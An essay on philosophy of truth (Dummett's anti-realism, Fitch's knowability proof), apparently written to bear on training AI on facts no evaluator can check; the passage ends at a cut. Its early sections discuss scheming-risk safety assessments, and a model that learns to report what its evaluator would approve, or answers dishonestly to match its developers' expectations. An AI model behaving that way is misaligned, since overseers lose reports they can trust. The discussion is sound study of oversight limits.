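# Truth beyond verification and why uncheckable facts can still be training targets for AI

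## Questions that have answers nobody can check

A verification-transcendent truth is one that nobody is, or perhaps could be, in a position to establish. Philosophers disagree about whether any exist. The disagreement now matters in practice because developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that a person or program judges to be good, and sometimes the judge cannot check the answers the developers most want.

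One standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), is whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock. Its triviality is useful because anyone can understand the question, yet nobody has any idea how to answer it.

The same entry includes the question of whether the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was odd or even. Palaeontologists can estimate totals of this kind. *Absolute abundance and preservation rate of Tyrannosaurus rex* (Science, 2021) combines the link between body mass and population density in living species with fossil evidence about T. rex. It estimates that about 20,000 animals past the juvenile stage were alive at any one time, over some 127,000 generations, for a total of roughly 2.5 billion. Griebeler (2023) reworked the calculation with a model of survival at each age and reached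 a lower total, about 1.7 billion according to Live Science's *1.7 billion Tyrannosaurus rexes walked the Earth before going extinct*. The two estimates differ by 800 million animals, but a difference of just one would change whether the total was odd or even.

A more pressing case comes from AI safety. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research into making the next AI system safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). This assessment could draw on a very large body of experiments and on arguments that no human reviewer can follow. Reviewers can still approve or reject it, but their approval does not settle whether the evidence supports the stated probability.

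### Truth, bivalence and realism

The ordinary notion of truth doesn't involve checking. *Bivalence and Determinacy* (Rumfitt, 2018) starts from Aristotle's account, in which a statement is true if things are as the speaker says they are, and false if they are not. For example, "The moon is spherical" is true if and only if the moon is spherical (*Realism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Verification is whatever a person does to establish that a statement is true, such as looking, counting, measuring or constructing a proof.

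Excluded middle and bivalence sound alike but are different principles. Excluded middle is a law of logic that allows anyone to assert "p or not p" for any p, such as "Socrates sneezed or he did not". Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Rumfitt reconstructs an argument from excluded middle to bivalence that he finds in Aristotle. Suppose a speaker states that p. By excluded middle, p or not p. If p, things are as the speaker says, so the statement is true. If not p, things are not as the speaker says, so the statement is false. The statement is therefore either true or false.

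Besides excluded middle, this argument depends on proof by cases, the rule that whatever follows from each of two alternatives follows from "one or the other". It also requires the statement to have one definite content. Rumfitt argues that if a statement has several equally legitimate readings, and things are as the speaker says on only some of them, then it is neither true nor false, even for someone who accepts excluded middle. This is a serious problem for borderline cases and questions with no answer at all, but hardly for the Socrates example, since a sneeze is a fairly definite event.

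Bivalence becomes contentious when applied to statements that may lie beyond all evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains why in its account of the Oxford philosopher who did most to shape the current debate. Suppose a historian believes that every statement about the past is true or false, but concedes that there may be no evidence either way for some of them. The historian must then accept that a statement can be true without evidence. This position rests on semantic realism, the view that we understand statements through truth conditions that may be met without anyone being able to detect it. Semantic anti-realism is the opposing view that a statement can be true only if it is possible to recognise that it is true.

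Dummett often wrote as though accepting bivalence was what made someone a realist. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, objected that a realist still needs some reason to endorse bivalence. It seems better to treat bivalence as the usual sign of realism and to define realism by its claim about truth conditions. Dummett saw a series of separate disputes over realism, so a person could be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past.

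According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-realists say at most that nobody at present has a warrant to assert of Socrates that "he sneezed or he did not". They do not claim that he neither sneezed nor failed to sneeze. Many of them use intuitionistic logic, which does not accept the law of excluded middle in every case. This logic grew out of a school of mathematics that equates the truth of a mathematical statement with the existence of a proof. If r follows from p and also from not-p, a classical logician concludes r, whereas an intuitionist must first establish p or establish not-p.

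Withholding assent is harder in the case of the dinosaurs. The argument is that if there were dinosaurs, there was some definite number of them, and every positive whole number is odd or even. Intuitionists accept the last step too, because anyone given a particular number can divide it by two and check. An anti-realist who wants to withhold assent must therefore dispute the claim that there was a definite number. That claim is open to dispute, because someone has to decide whether birds and unhatched eggs count, and which animal in a gradual line of descent was the first dinosaur. But suppose a stipulation settles all of that. Then either "the number was odd" or "the number was even" is true, and almost certainly nobody will ever learn which. This is about as strong a case for undetectable truth as a single example can provide. Anti-realists reply that people who find it obvious that one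 of the two sentences is true are extending the notion of truth beyond the cases in which they learned to use it. That objection depends on Dummett's general arguments about meaning.

### Four grades of inaccessibility

"Nobody can check" covers several situations, and we can rank them by what a check would require. Here, an evaluator is the person, model or procedure that judges an answer.

1. **Not checked yet.** The evaluator has the means to check and has not used them.
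2. **Checkable only by someone better placed.** Another person or system has evidence, instruments or skill that the evaluator lacks.
3. **Checkable only in principle.** Nobody has the means now, but the evidence exists and some conceivable procedure would settle the question.
4. **Never checkable.** No procedure that anyone could carry out from now on would settle it, usually because the evidence has gone.

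A question's grade depends on who is evaluating it and when, as the discovery of Neptune shows. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016), Le Verrier's letter reached Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, on 23 September 1846. That night Galle read out star positions from the telescope while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they came to one that the chart did not show. It lay about 1 degree from the calculated position, according to NASA's *175 Years Ago*. The following night it had moved against the stars, as a planet would.

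Neptune existed all along, regardless of who could check. In 1500, before there were telescopes, its existence was checkable only in principle. On the afternoon of 23 September 1846, Galle had not yet checked, but he could, because he had a telescope and the letter predicting the planet's position, and the star chart he needed was in the director's office. For a Berlin shopkeeper that same afternoon, Neptune's existence was checkable only by someone better placed.

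The telescope was not enough by itself either. NASA notes that Galileo observed Neptune in 1612 without recognising it as a planet. Krajnović recounts that James Challis, who was searching for the predicted planet from Cambridge in the summer of 1846, recorded it three times but failed to identify it. Being better placed can therefore mean being better able to interpret the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern example, in which an autonomous drone sends its operator a camera feed and laser range-finder data. The operator receives everything that the drone's AI receives but cannot interpret the laser data, so the AI may judge the size and distance of objects much better from the same evidence.

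Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for an agent if the agent has no immediate access to it when making a decision. In their terms, Galle's telescope added an input to his decision. An agent can still know a latent fact well. Neptune's position was latent for Le Verrier, but he calculated it to within about a degree.

Questions can also become harder to check as time passes. A jailer in the cell could have heard Socrates sneeze. *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner, 2015) illustrates how such evidence disappears with an example Turner credits to the philosopher Elliott Sober. A ball released from anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and its position there gives no clue to where it started.

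Turner's own experience shows the risk of saying too quickly that a question can never be answered. In 2005 and 2007 he predicted that scientists would probably not be able to determine the colours of the dinosaurs, which was a sensible prediction given what people then knew about fossils. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny pigment-bearing structures whose shape correlates with colour in living birds. By 2010 palaeontologists had inferred that *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Turner still thinks it would be too conservative to stop making such predictions, and he denies that one success shows the fossil record to be full of answers.

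The odd-or-even question still looks much more likely to remain uncheckable than the colour question did. A single well-preserved feather can carry evidence of colour, but the parity of the total depends on every animal that ever lived. For T. rex, the 2021 calculation gave a recovery rate of one known fossil per 80 million individuals.

The safety assessment is harder to classify. If reviewers cannot follow its argument, at best someone better placed could check it, and the only candidate may be the AI system that wrote it. A more direct way to test whether the next system is safe would be to deploy it and see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues rule this out as a way of correcting mistakes, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead to catastrophe before anyone caught the error. Some evidence about the system may well arrive eventually, but too late to inform the decision whether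 to deploy it.

### Training on an evaluator's verdict

In the simplest arrangement, a model produces an answer and an evaluator judges it, giving a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model gives more of the kind of answers the evaluator judges good.

The best that a conscientious evaluator can do is to reward answers that agree with its own best guess. Write Y for the fact in question and D for the model's answer. Friedl and colleagues define the reward, in effect, as:

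reward = 1 if D is the value y with the highest Pr(Y = y | what the evaluator observes), and 0 otherwise.

The actual value of Y affects the reward only through whatever evidence of it reaches the evaluator. They acknowledge that even this is optimistic, since the formula assumes that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world.

Their running example is an AI weather reporter. The AI and its developers see the same measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The *target* is the property that training is meant to produce in the model's answers, and the developers judge the training scheme against it. Here, the target might be that the answers match whether the sun shone. The *training signal* is the quantity that the developers compute and use to update the model. Here, it is 1 if the answer agrees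 with their guess from the three measurements and 0 otherwise. If the sun came out on a day whose measurements suggested thick cloud, a model that answers "yes" gets 0.

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it matches what the answerer believes. Galle's statement to Le Verrier that the planet "really exists" was truthful because the planet did exist. An astronomer who said in 1840 that no planet lay beyond Uranus, and believed it, gave an honest answer that was not truthful. If the weather model estimates that sunshine was more likely, but answers "no sun" because its developers will expect cloud, and the day was in fact overcast, its answer is truthful but dishonest.

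Friedl and colleagues define an honest model as one that gives the value it considers most probable given what it observes. They point out that an agent can always be honest, even with a limited view of the world, but cannot be expected to be right about everything. This definition assumes that a model has beliefs definite enough to report, and researchers disagree about how far current systems do.

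The gap between target and signal matters even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. One model learns to report whether the code works. Another becomes an *evaluation simulator*, a model that reports what its evaluator (here, the engineer) would say. Both models give the same answers on the training examples and receive the same reward. Their answers differ when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where a developer would most want help.

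Training that aims at the fact itself, rather than at what the evaluator would accept, faces a practical difficulty because nobody can put an unobserved fact into a reward formula. It also faces a philosophical difficulty, though a narrower one than it may appear. Anti-realists tie truth to the possibility of recognising it, not to the verdict of a particular reviewer. When the engineer misses a bug that a better engineer could find, a realist and an anti-realist can therefore agree that the code is faulty and the label wrong. They disagree about Socrates' sneeze, where the realist can name the fact itself as the target and the anti-realist doubts that truth extends beyond what someone could recognise. An error in a safety assessment that a better-placed reviewer could find is like the bug, so a developer can worry that approval is the wrong target without first settling the disagreement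 between realists and anti-realists.

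## Dummett's two arguments that truth cannot outrun verification

Anti-realists' doubt comes from two of Dummett's arguments about what it is to understand a sentence, not from any claim to know something about Socrates' last night that realists have missed. The manifestation argument concerns how speakers show that they understand a sentence, and the acquisition argument concerns how they could have learned to understand it.

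Both arguments apply to sentences that Dummett called undecidable, meaning that speakers have no procedure for finding out in a finite time whether the sentence is true. *The Manifestation Challenge* (Shahmir and HosseinKhani, 2018) gives the example "Cyrus the Great smiled before his death", supposing that Cyrus died alone. "This soup is salty" is decidable, because anyone can taste the soup.

### The manifestation argument

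Dummett took from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work the slogan that meaning is use. In a passage on mathematics that he meant to apply to statements of every kind, he wrote that a statement's meaning "determines and is exhaustively determined by its use". His reason was that meaning is a matter of communication. The powers of a chess piece consist in its role in the game, and nothing in one player's mind can add to them. The argument runs as follows:

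1. To understand a sentence is to know its meaning. For the realist, this is knowing the condition under which the sentence is true, even if that condition can hold without anyone being able to detect it.
2. A speaker's knowledge of meaning must be able to show fully in the speaker's use of the sentence.
3. Using a sentence consists in responding to conditions that speakers can detect, such as evidence for or against it.
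4. No response to a detectable condition can show that a speaker knows what it would be for an undetectable one to hold.
5. Undetectable truth conditions therefore cannot be what speakers understand.

The argument depends heavily on its second premise. In Dummett's words, a speaker's knowledge "must be capable of being fully manifested by his linguistic practice". Wright (1989), in *Misconstruals Made Manifest*, calls this the manifestability principle. In 1973 Dummett concluded that realists credit speakers of undecidable sentences with "knowledge which transcends the capacity to manifest that knowledge".

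Wright uses taste to show what full manifestation would look like. People who understand "This is salty" can taste a sample and tell whether the sentence is true. They can also weigh indirect evidence for it, draw inferences from it, or report that the cook believes it. Wright regards the tasting as the core of their understanding and the rest as "neighbourhood" abilities. Someone who sees only in monochrome might learn many indirect grounds for calling a tomato red, but we would still hesitate to say that they fully understood "red". People have only neighbourhood abilities with a sentence about an unrecorded moment in the remote past.

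The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* reports a further reason Dummett had for tying truth to practice. Suppose that overnight everything yellow turned orange and everything orange turned yellow, while human perception changed so that nobody noticed. If the two words kept their truth conditions, people would now say many false things, and the falsehood would make no difference to anything they did. If the words changed their meanings instead, they did so without any observable change in how people used them. Dummett found both results unacceptable. A determined realist can accept the first, since realism allows widespread undetected error, so the example will mostly persuade people who already think that truth has to matter in practice.

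### The acquisition argument

The other argument starts from the way children learn to talk. Shahmir and HosseinKhani set out its steps, which for the sentence about Socrates come to this:

1. According to the realist, understanding the sentence is knowing a truth condition that may hold undetectably.
2. Children acquire their linguistic abilities through training by other speakers, in public situations that teacher and child can both recognise.
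3. No such situation could show a child what it is for the condition to hold unrecognised.
4. Children therefore cannot learn the meaning that the realist attributes to the sentence.

People do learn to understand the sentence, so the realist must have described its meaning wrongly. The argument is about children, but the worry also applies to anything that learns only from feedback on its behaviour.

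The manifestation argument has independent force only if the acquisition argument falls short of proof. Wright points out that if considerations about learning showed that nobody could have the realist's kind of understanding, there would be nothing to manifest, so the manifestation argument would have no purpose.

### What a child could learn

A child who has learned "sneeze", "asleep" and "the night before", along with the rules for putting words together, can understand the sentence about Socrates on first hearing it, without having watched him sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the compositionality reply and regards it as perhaps the most persuasive answer to the manifestation argument also. Speakers need access to what the parts of the sentence stand for, which they have.

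Anti-realists agree that speakers build sentences from parts, but they dispute what the resulting sentences mean. In their view, saying of Socrates "he sneezed or he did not, whatever anyone believes" only shows the realist's habit of stretching "true" too far. According to the encyclopedia, a mistaken reading may still be learnable. A child could start from "I am sneezing now or I am not sneezing now" and apply the same pattern to Socrates. The acquisition argument is that such a meaning cannot be learned, so one possible way of learning it seems enough to refute the argument, though it does not show that ordinary speakers actually learned it that way.

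Tense provides another route. Suppose the jailer truly says at midnight, "Socrates is sneezing." Then anyone who says the next morning "Socrates sneezed last night" also speaks truly, as does anyone who makes the corresponding statement 2,400 years later. Philosophers call these connections truth-value links. Children who master them learn that a past-tense statement is true because of how things were at the time. The links don't require evidence to survive, so the statement apparently stays true after the jailer has died and every trace of the sneeze has gone.

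Dummett considered this reply in "The Reality of the Past" (1969). He did not want his anti-realist to reject the links, which seem basic to our understanding of the past tense. The anti-realist answers that children also learn the past tense from memories and other evidence, so the truth of a linked past-tense statement is still a matter of what someone could justify. But the jailer can justify the present-tense statement tonight, and in a hundred years nobody will be able to justify the past-tense one. The anti-realist can keep both the links and this view of truth by relativising judgements to the evidence available when they are made. The jailer may then say tonight that the past-tense statement will be true in a hundred years, and speakers a century later may decline to assert it. This position is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary thought that what happened remains a fact, whoever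 is speaking.

The links also give the realist only limited help, because they infer the truth of a past-tense statement from a present-tense statement that was true at the time. If no jailer was there and nobody heard anything, the anti-realist can ask what entitles us to say that "Socrates is sneezing" was true or false that night. The links therefore support realism much better for facts that somebody witnessed than for facts that nobody did.

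Learning the word "or" might be the last step a child needs to understand that there can be truths nobody can check. We say that a tossed coin will land heads or tails, or that one of a million lottery tickets will win, without being able to say which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is arguably the point of the word, since it lets speakers tell others which possibilities are open. From such cases a learner could move to "the number of dinosaurs was odd or even", and then to the idea that one of the two is true although nobody will ever know which.

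An anti-realist can accept the coin and the lottery. Wright's 1981 paper on Dummett gives a rule that lets a speaker assert "A or B" if the speaker can recognise that some effective method would turn the available information into grounds for A or grounds for B. The coin meets this rule because anyone can wait for it to land. Dummett worried about a harder example, in which someone sees a child run across the street and says "A boy or a girl is running across the street." Perhaps the speaker could have looked more closely, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is difficult to say exactly what "could have" means here. No one can look more closely at the dinosaurs, so the anti-realist has to question whether there was a definite number at all.

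Developmental psychology bears on the premise that children learn everything about meaning from public training. In eye-tracking experiments, four-month-olds seem to represent an object partly hidden by a barrier as continuing behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as evidence that content about undetected conditions is in place very early, while conceding that it does not show public use to be irrelevant to meaning. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether truth can outrun verification, because someone can always look behind the barrier. The infant's expectation concerns something that nobody has checked yet, and an anti-realist accepts facts of that kind. The experiments do suggest that children bring some ideas about unobserved objects to their first language lessons, which an account of learning that starts from training alone leaves out.

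### Must understanding show fully in use?

Many critics think that the manifestability principle is behaviourism, the doctrine that talk of the mind reduces to talk of outward behaviour. W. V. O. Quine accepted behaviourism about language, writing that a psychologist may or may not be a behaviourist but "in linguistics one has no choice". Noam Chomsky and John Burgess argued that if Dummett wants to reduce knowledge of meaning to behaviour, that is a reason to reject his requirement. For realists who think of understanding as a mental state, a word has its meaning through its role in thought, and communication is only one of its uses. Chomsky also held that speakers have unconscious knowledge of grammatical rules. Dummett replied that this was at best "an explanatory hypothesis, not a systematisation of facts open to view".

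Experiments on reasoning give the critics some support. In studies described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, university students judge arguments such as "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels." Most say that the conclusion does not follow, although it does. Their answers suggest that they do not know the rule, but they also take longer, are less confident, look back at the premises more often, and show higher skin conductance than when they judge arguments with believable conclusions. The psychologist Wim De Neys concluded from these measurements that the students detect the conflict between logic and belief even when they answer wrongly.

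If that is right, a person can have some grasp of a rule even though their verdicts conceal it, which counts against the word "fully" in Dummett's principle. But this doesn't fully make the realist's case. People can find out by thinking whether a conclusion follows, so the students' sweating palms reveal a sensitivity to something detectable.

Other philosophers defend the principle without behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sanford Shieh, who argued in 1998 that its basis is conceptual. Shieh reads Dummett as claiming that we cannot form a clearly coherent idea of two speakers who attach different meanings to a sentence yet agree completely about what would justify asserting it. On this reading, Dummett was not worried about how we find out what other people mean. This argument is much better than an appeal to behaviourism and has some plausibility, but a realist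 may be able to accept it. Suppose that any two people who agree about what would count as evidence of a sneeze mean the same thing by "Socrates sneezed". It doesn't follow that they both mean something about evidence. They could both mean that Socrates sneezed, and agree about the evidence because they know what sneezes are like.

One can also dispute what follows from the slogan "meaning is use". Vignolo (2010), in *Meaning, Classical Logic and Semantic Realism*, distinguishes two ways of understanding it. The first, which Vignolo attributes to Dummett, explains meaning through truth, and so commits its adherents to tying truth to what people can know. The second keeps the theory of meaning separate from the theory of truth, so someone who accepts it can agree that meaning is use and still hold that a sentence may be true even if no one can detect that it is.

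In a 1981 reply, John McDowell accepted the manifestability principle and claimed that realists satisfy it every day. For example, a competent speaker can use "John was brave" to assert that John was brave, even if John has died and left no evidence either way. It is a platitude that this assertion is true if and only if John was brave, so a speaker who knows what the sentence asserts also knows its truth condition. The speaker shows this knowledge by making the assertion when the occasion arises. Because the sentence is undecidable, the speaker may be unable to recognise whether the condition holds. McDowell concluded that ordinary assertion is enough to manifest the knowledge that realism requires.

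Wright granted the platitude but denied that it helps. It lets us say that speakers know truth conditions, but it doesn't settle whether truth can outrun evidence. He thought McDowell had confused sentences we have no guaranteed way to decide with sentences that could be true undetectably. In *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past*, Pataut states the anti-realist's complaint more sharply: nobody has yet manifested knowledge that "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" could be true while there is no evidence for it.

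Speakers could not settle the matter just by declaring themselves realists. Wright imagines someone who insists that a situation could be funny even if no human being could ever be brought to find it funny. Most of us would reply that this person has misdescribed what "funny" means, and we would appeal to how people use the word. Wright therefore wants something in our practice with statements about the past, such as a pattern of inference or a kind of evidence we accept, that is best explained by our thinking of their truth as independent of evidence.

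Shahmir and HosseinKhani think that this asks too much of speakers. We expect a competent speaker to know how to use the sentence "John was brave", but not to have a view about whether truth transcends evidence. They add that nobody requires speakers to show that they grasp truth as tied to evidence either, though the anti-realist thinks this is how they grasp it. This seems a fair reply to the charge that realism is incoherent. It is a weaker defence of the claim that our ordinary understanding is realist, because if nothing in our practice favours either conception, the realist cannot cite that practice in support.

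According to Shahmir and HosseinKhani, the argument began as an attempt to refute realism and became a challenge to realists to point to an ability that manifests their conception of truth. Wright admitted in 1989 that he had "no general, conclusive proof" that realism and the manifestability principle are incompatible, and he was much less confident than he had been ten years earlier that realists could never meet the challenge. In *What is the Manifestation Argument?*, Miller (2002) separates a strong version of the challenge from a weak one. Miller argues that anti-realists have in effect conceded that realism can meet the strong version, and that the weak version is unmotivated but realists can meet it anyway. In *Manifestability and semantic realism*, Gamble (2003) criticises that defence for relying on a platitude like McDowell's, and objects more generally to defending realism within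 the framework that Dummett took from Wittgenstein.

### No warrant is weaker than no fact

Even if the arguments succeed, they do not show that there is no fact about whether Socrates sneezed. An anti-realist who uses intuitionistic logic cannot consistently say that there is no such fact. Let S be "Socrates sneezed", and suppose that "S or not-S" is false. If S held, "S or not-S" would hold, so S does not hold. But then not-S holds, so "S or not-S" holds after all, which contradicts the supposition. Intuitionists accept every step, so they can decline to assert "S or not-S" but cannot consistently deny it.

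In a 1981 paper, Wright explains why an anti-realist might decline to assert "A or not-A" for every statement A. Suppose that a speaker may assert "not A" only when the evidence justifies saying that no investigation, however thorough, will ever justify A. Wright's example is the prediction that people will some day be able to travel at nearly light speed. Nothing we know justifies the prediction or rules out that evidence for it will turn up, and no method is sure to settle the matter. So we are not in a position to assert that people either will or will not be able to travel that fast. For Dummett, a theory of meaning leads to a reform of logic in this way. People reasoning about the distant past, for example, could no longer take "A or not-A" for granted.

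But the rule for "not" gives odd results outside mathematics. Dummett's example was a man called Jones, now dead, who never faced danger. We can be sure that no evidence of Jones's bravery will ever emerge, so by this rule we may assert that Jones was not brave. By the same reasoning, we may assert that Socrates did not sneeze. Wright remarks that, under this rule, we might even be entitled to deny nearly every undecided statement if we heard that a nuclear attack was imminent. He left open how an anti-realist should explain negation for ordinary statements, and without such an explanation the case for revising logic is incomplete.

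Wright also found two ways for an anti-realist to keep classical logic. The first develops a suggestion of Dummett's. It counts a statement about the past as true if it holds in every sufficiently detailed and consistent history of the world that we have no present reason to doubt. Socrates sneezes in some of these histories and not in others, so neither "he sneezed" nor "he did not" is true. But "he sneezed or he did not" is true because it holds in all of them, so excluded middle holds even though bivalence fails. The second treats the disputed laws as conventions that help fix the meaning of "or" and "not". By analogy, someone who had learned to use foot rules and yard rules by practice alone could discover that four feet are not a yard, but not that three feet are exactly a yard. The equation is a convention that makes the two measures more precise. So reasoning classically about Socrates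 does not commit anyone to a hidden fact about him.

Dummett's programme faces a further difficulty. If our habit of reasoning by excluded middle about the past shows that we understand the past as realists do, the manifestation challenge has been met and the habit needs no reform. If the habit doesn't show this, it is hard to see why doubts about realism should count against it. Dummett replied that our use of simple statements on their own must already fully show how we understand them, so a realist conception that appears only in our use of complex statements is a mistake. Wright was somewhat sceptical that anyone could establish this requirement on simple statements.

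A defender of uncheckable facts needn't defend bivalence, the view that every statement is true or false. Wright distinguished four views in what Dummett called realism: that bivalence holds even for statements we have no sure way of deciding, that some truths may be impossible to verify, that understanding any statement is knowing its truth condition, and that something must make each true statement true. He argued that neither of the first two implies the other. If we accept bivalence without a sure method of decision, we must admit that we cannot guarantee that every truth can be verified. But to conclude that some truth might be impossible to verify, we must infer "possibly not P" from "we cannot guarantee that P", and intuitionists reject that inference. Conversely, a person can hold that some truths are impossible to verify and still deny bivalence because some statements are vague.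 Wright took the second view to be the central doctrine of realism because Dummett's arguments attack it most directly.

### Dummett on the past

Dummett was never comfortable with what his arguments implied about history. In 1969 he reluctantly endorsed the view that a statement about the past can be true only because of traces that exist now, such as memories and documents. In an example from Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, someone finds a fossil, and it is true that a dinosaur was here. If the fossil is then destroyed and everyone forgets it, the anti-realist can no longer count the dinosaur's presence as part of reality, a consequence Dummett came to find repugnant.

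Dummett's later view appeared in *Truth and the Past* (2004) and in a paper of 2005. One argument for it uses Leonhard Euler's proof that nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg without crossing at least one of them twice. In the example, an observer at each bridge leaves as soon as a walker has crossed it, and later reports the crossing without giving the time. Together the reports verify that the walker crossed every bridge, so the walker must have crossed some bridge twice. No one saw that happen, and it is too late to look, but an observer who had stayed could have seen it. Valid reasoning is supposed to carry truth from premises to conclusion, so Dummett concluded that truth must extend to what someone could have verified. His criterion for whether an observable event occurred is whether an observer suitably placed in space and time would have observed it.

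This restores many lost facts. If the jailer heard Socrates sneeze, told nobody and died, the statement is true because someone was in a position to verify it. The later view also covers events that nobody saw but that left evidence. In Moretti's example, a parrot is found dead on the couch, with feathers all over the room and more in the cat's claws. From this indirect evidence, we can be sure that an observer in the room would have seen the cat kill the parrot.

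Dummett's view is less clear for past events with no witnesses and no surviving evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the criterion in *Truth and the Past* (2004) to give definite truth values even to statements about times before there were people. It contrasts this with his Gifford lectures, published in 2006, where a proposition is true only if we are or were in a position to establish it. Moretti reads Dummett more strictly, and the passages Moretti quotes support this. Dummett wrote that a claim about what an observer would have seen holds only if there is some ground for it, and that there may be no ground either way. He said that insisting there must have been something definite to see already assumes realism.

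On that reading, if Socrates was alone and left no sign, the new criterion does not let us say that it is either true or false that he sneezed. Dummett went further than intuitionists, who are usually more cautious, and held that a statement with no ground for or against it is neither true nor false, although nobody could know that this was so of any particular statement.

Moretti argues that, on Dummett's account, the killing of the parrot drops out of reality just as the dinosaur did. Once the owner has cleaned the room and everyone has forgotten the episode, no one has grounds for saying what an observer would have seen. Dummett might reply that he defined a possible observation by the physical stimuli present at the time, and that light did travel from the cat to a place where an observer could have stood. But someone who has lost all the evidence can say that only by assuming that the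 room was in some definite state when nobody was looking. Whether the number of dinosaurs was odd or even is an even harder case, because the criterion covers things that an observer could report seeing, and no one could have seen every dinosaur.

### The premise that decides the dispute

A person who believes in uncheckable facts only has to defend the claim that some statements can be true undetectably, which is less than Dummett's picture of realism suggests. Bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, can fail for borderline cases of baldness without affecting the Socrates example. This person also doesn't have to show how children in fact acquire the idea of undetectable truth, since the acquisition argument fails if they could acquire it by combining familiar words.

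According to Wright, meeting the manifestation challenge would show only that our understanding allows for undetectable truths, not that there are any. In 1989 he thought the anti-realist's strongest argument was a different one, drawn from Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. It is meant to show that there can be no undetectable truths, even if our understanding allows for them, because nobody could ever confirm that such a statement fitted the state of affairs. A separate argument, the proof that some truths are unknowable, needs no theory of how speakers understand sentences.

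Dummett's two arguments depend almost entirely on the manifestability principle, and above all on its requirement that understanding be "fully" manifestable. Wright acknowledges that anti-realists treat the principle as inviolable and that without it they have no challenge to realism. A weaker principle, that understanding a sentence must make some difference to what a speaker can do, is hard to deny, and realists satisfy it easily. People who understand the sentence about Socrates know that a jailer in the cell might have heard him, that a letter from the jailer would be evidence, and that a sneeze would have made the sentence true whether or not anyone wrote the letter. The anti-realist has to show either that the last of these adds nothing to the first two or that we don't really understand it. Shieh's argument that speakers who agree about the evidence must agree in meaning is the best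 support available for this, but a realist can accept it and still hold that an unrecorded sneeze would have made the sentence true.

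## The proof that some truths cannot be known

A much shorter argument against tying truth to verification starts from the knowability principle, that every truth could be known by someone. Many anti-realists accept this principle for reasons like Dummett's. In classical logic, it implies that every truth is in fact known by someone at some time, which hardly anyone believes.

The principle was attractive as a middle way between two other views of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains that equating truth with what God would know does nothing to make truth intelligible, while equating it with what people actually know leaves nothing to discover.

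The logician Alonzo Church set out the proof in 1945, in an anonymous referee's report on a paper by Frederic Fitch. Fitch published the proof in 1963 and credited the referee, whom scholars identified as Church only in 2005.

### Fitch's proof line by line

Kp means "someone, at some time, knows that p". The knowability principle is that, for every p, if p is true, then it is possible that Kp. Suppose also that at least one truth is never known by anyone, and let p be one such truth.

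1. p and not-Kp. This is the supposition.
2. If p and not-Kp, then possibly K(p and not-Kp). The principle covers every statement, including the conjunction on line 1.
3. Possibly K(p and not-Kp). This follows from lines 1 and 2.

The next six lines show that line 3 is false, without using either the principle or the supposition.

4. K(p and not-Kp). Assume this in order to refute it.
5. Kp and K(not-Kp). Anyone who knows a conjunction knows each half of it.
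6. Kp and not-Kp. Whatever someone knows is true, so the second half of line 5 gives not-Kp.
7. Not K(p and not-Kp). Line 6 is a contradiction, so the assumption on line 4 is false.
8. Necessarily, not K(p and not-Kp). Line 7 no longer depends on any assumption, and whatever we can prove from no assumptions is necessary.
9. It is not possible that K(p and not-Kp). If something is necessarily false, it is impossible.

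Lines 3 and 9 contradict each other, so anyone who keeps the principle must give up the supposition.

10. There is no p such that p and not-Kp.
11. For every p, if p, then Kp. If p is true, line 10 rules out not-Kp, and in classical logic ruling out not-Kp establishes Kp.

Lines 4 to 9 matter even to people who don't accept the principle. They hold for any p, so if p is a truth that nobody ever knows, then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is a truth that nobody could know.

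Philosophers disagree about whether this is a paradox. Timothy Williamson, who has written on the proof since 1982, calls it an embarrassment for theories whose proponents overlooked a simple counterexample. Walters, in *Introduction to Conditionals, Paradox, and Probability*, suggests reading it as a result about the structural limits of knowledge, in which case the principle seems obviously false. Others find it strange that a few modest steps turn a moderate view of truth into an absurd one.

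### The coins in the jar

Suppose a jar on a kitchen shelf held an odd number of coins, and the owner spent them by the handful without ever counting. Nobody ever finds out that the number was odd. It would have been easy to find out, because anyone could have tipped the coins onto the table and counted them. But nobody could have known the conjunction "the number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was". Counting the coins reveals that the first half is true, but makes the second half false. If nobody counts them, the second half stays true, and the owner might even know that it is, but then nobody knows the first half. A person could know either half alone but not both together. (Definitions of truth that mention an ideal judge face related trouble, since the judge's investigation can change the facts.)

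We can't identify the unknowable truth in this example either. If nobody ever learns whether the number was odd or even, then one of two conjunctions is true and unknowable: "it was odd, and nobody ever knows that" or "it was even, and nobody ever knows that".

### Doubts about the conjunction rule

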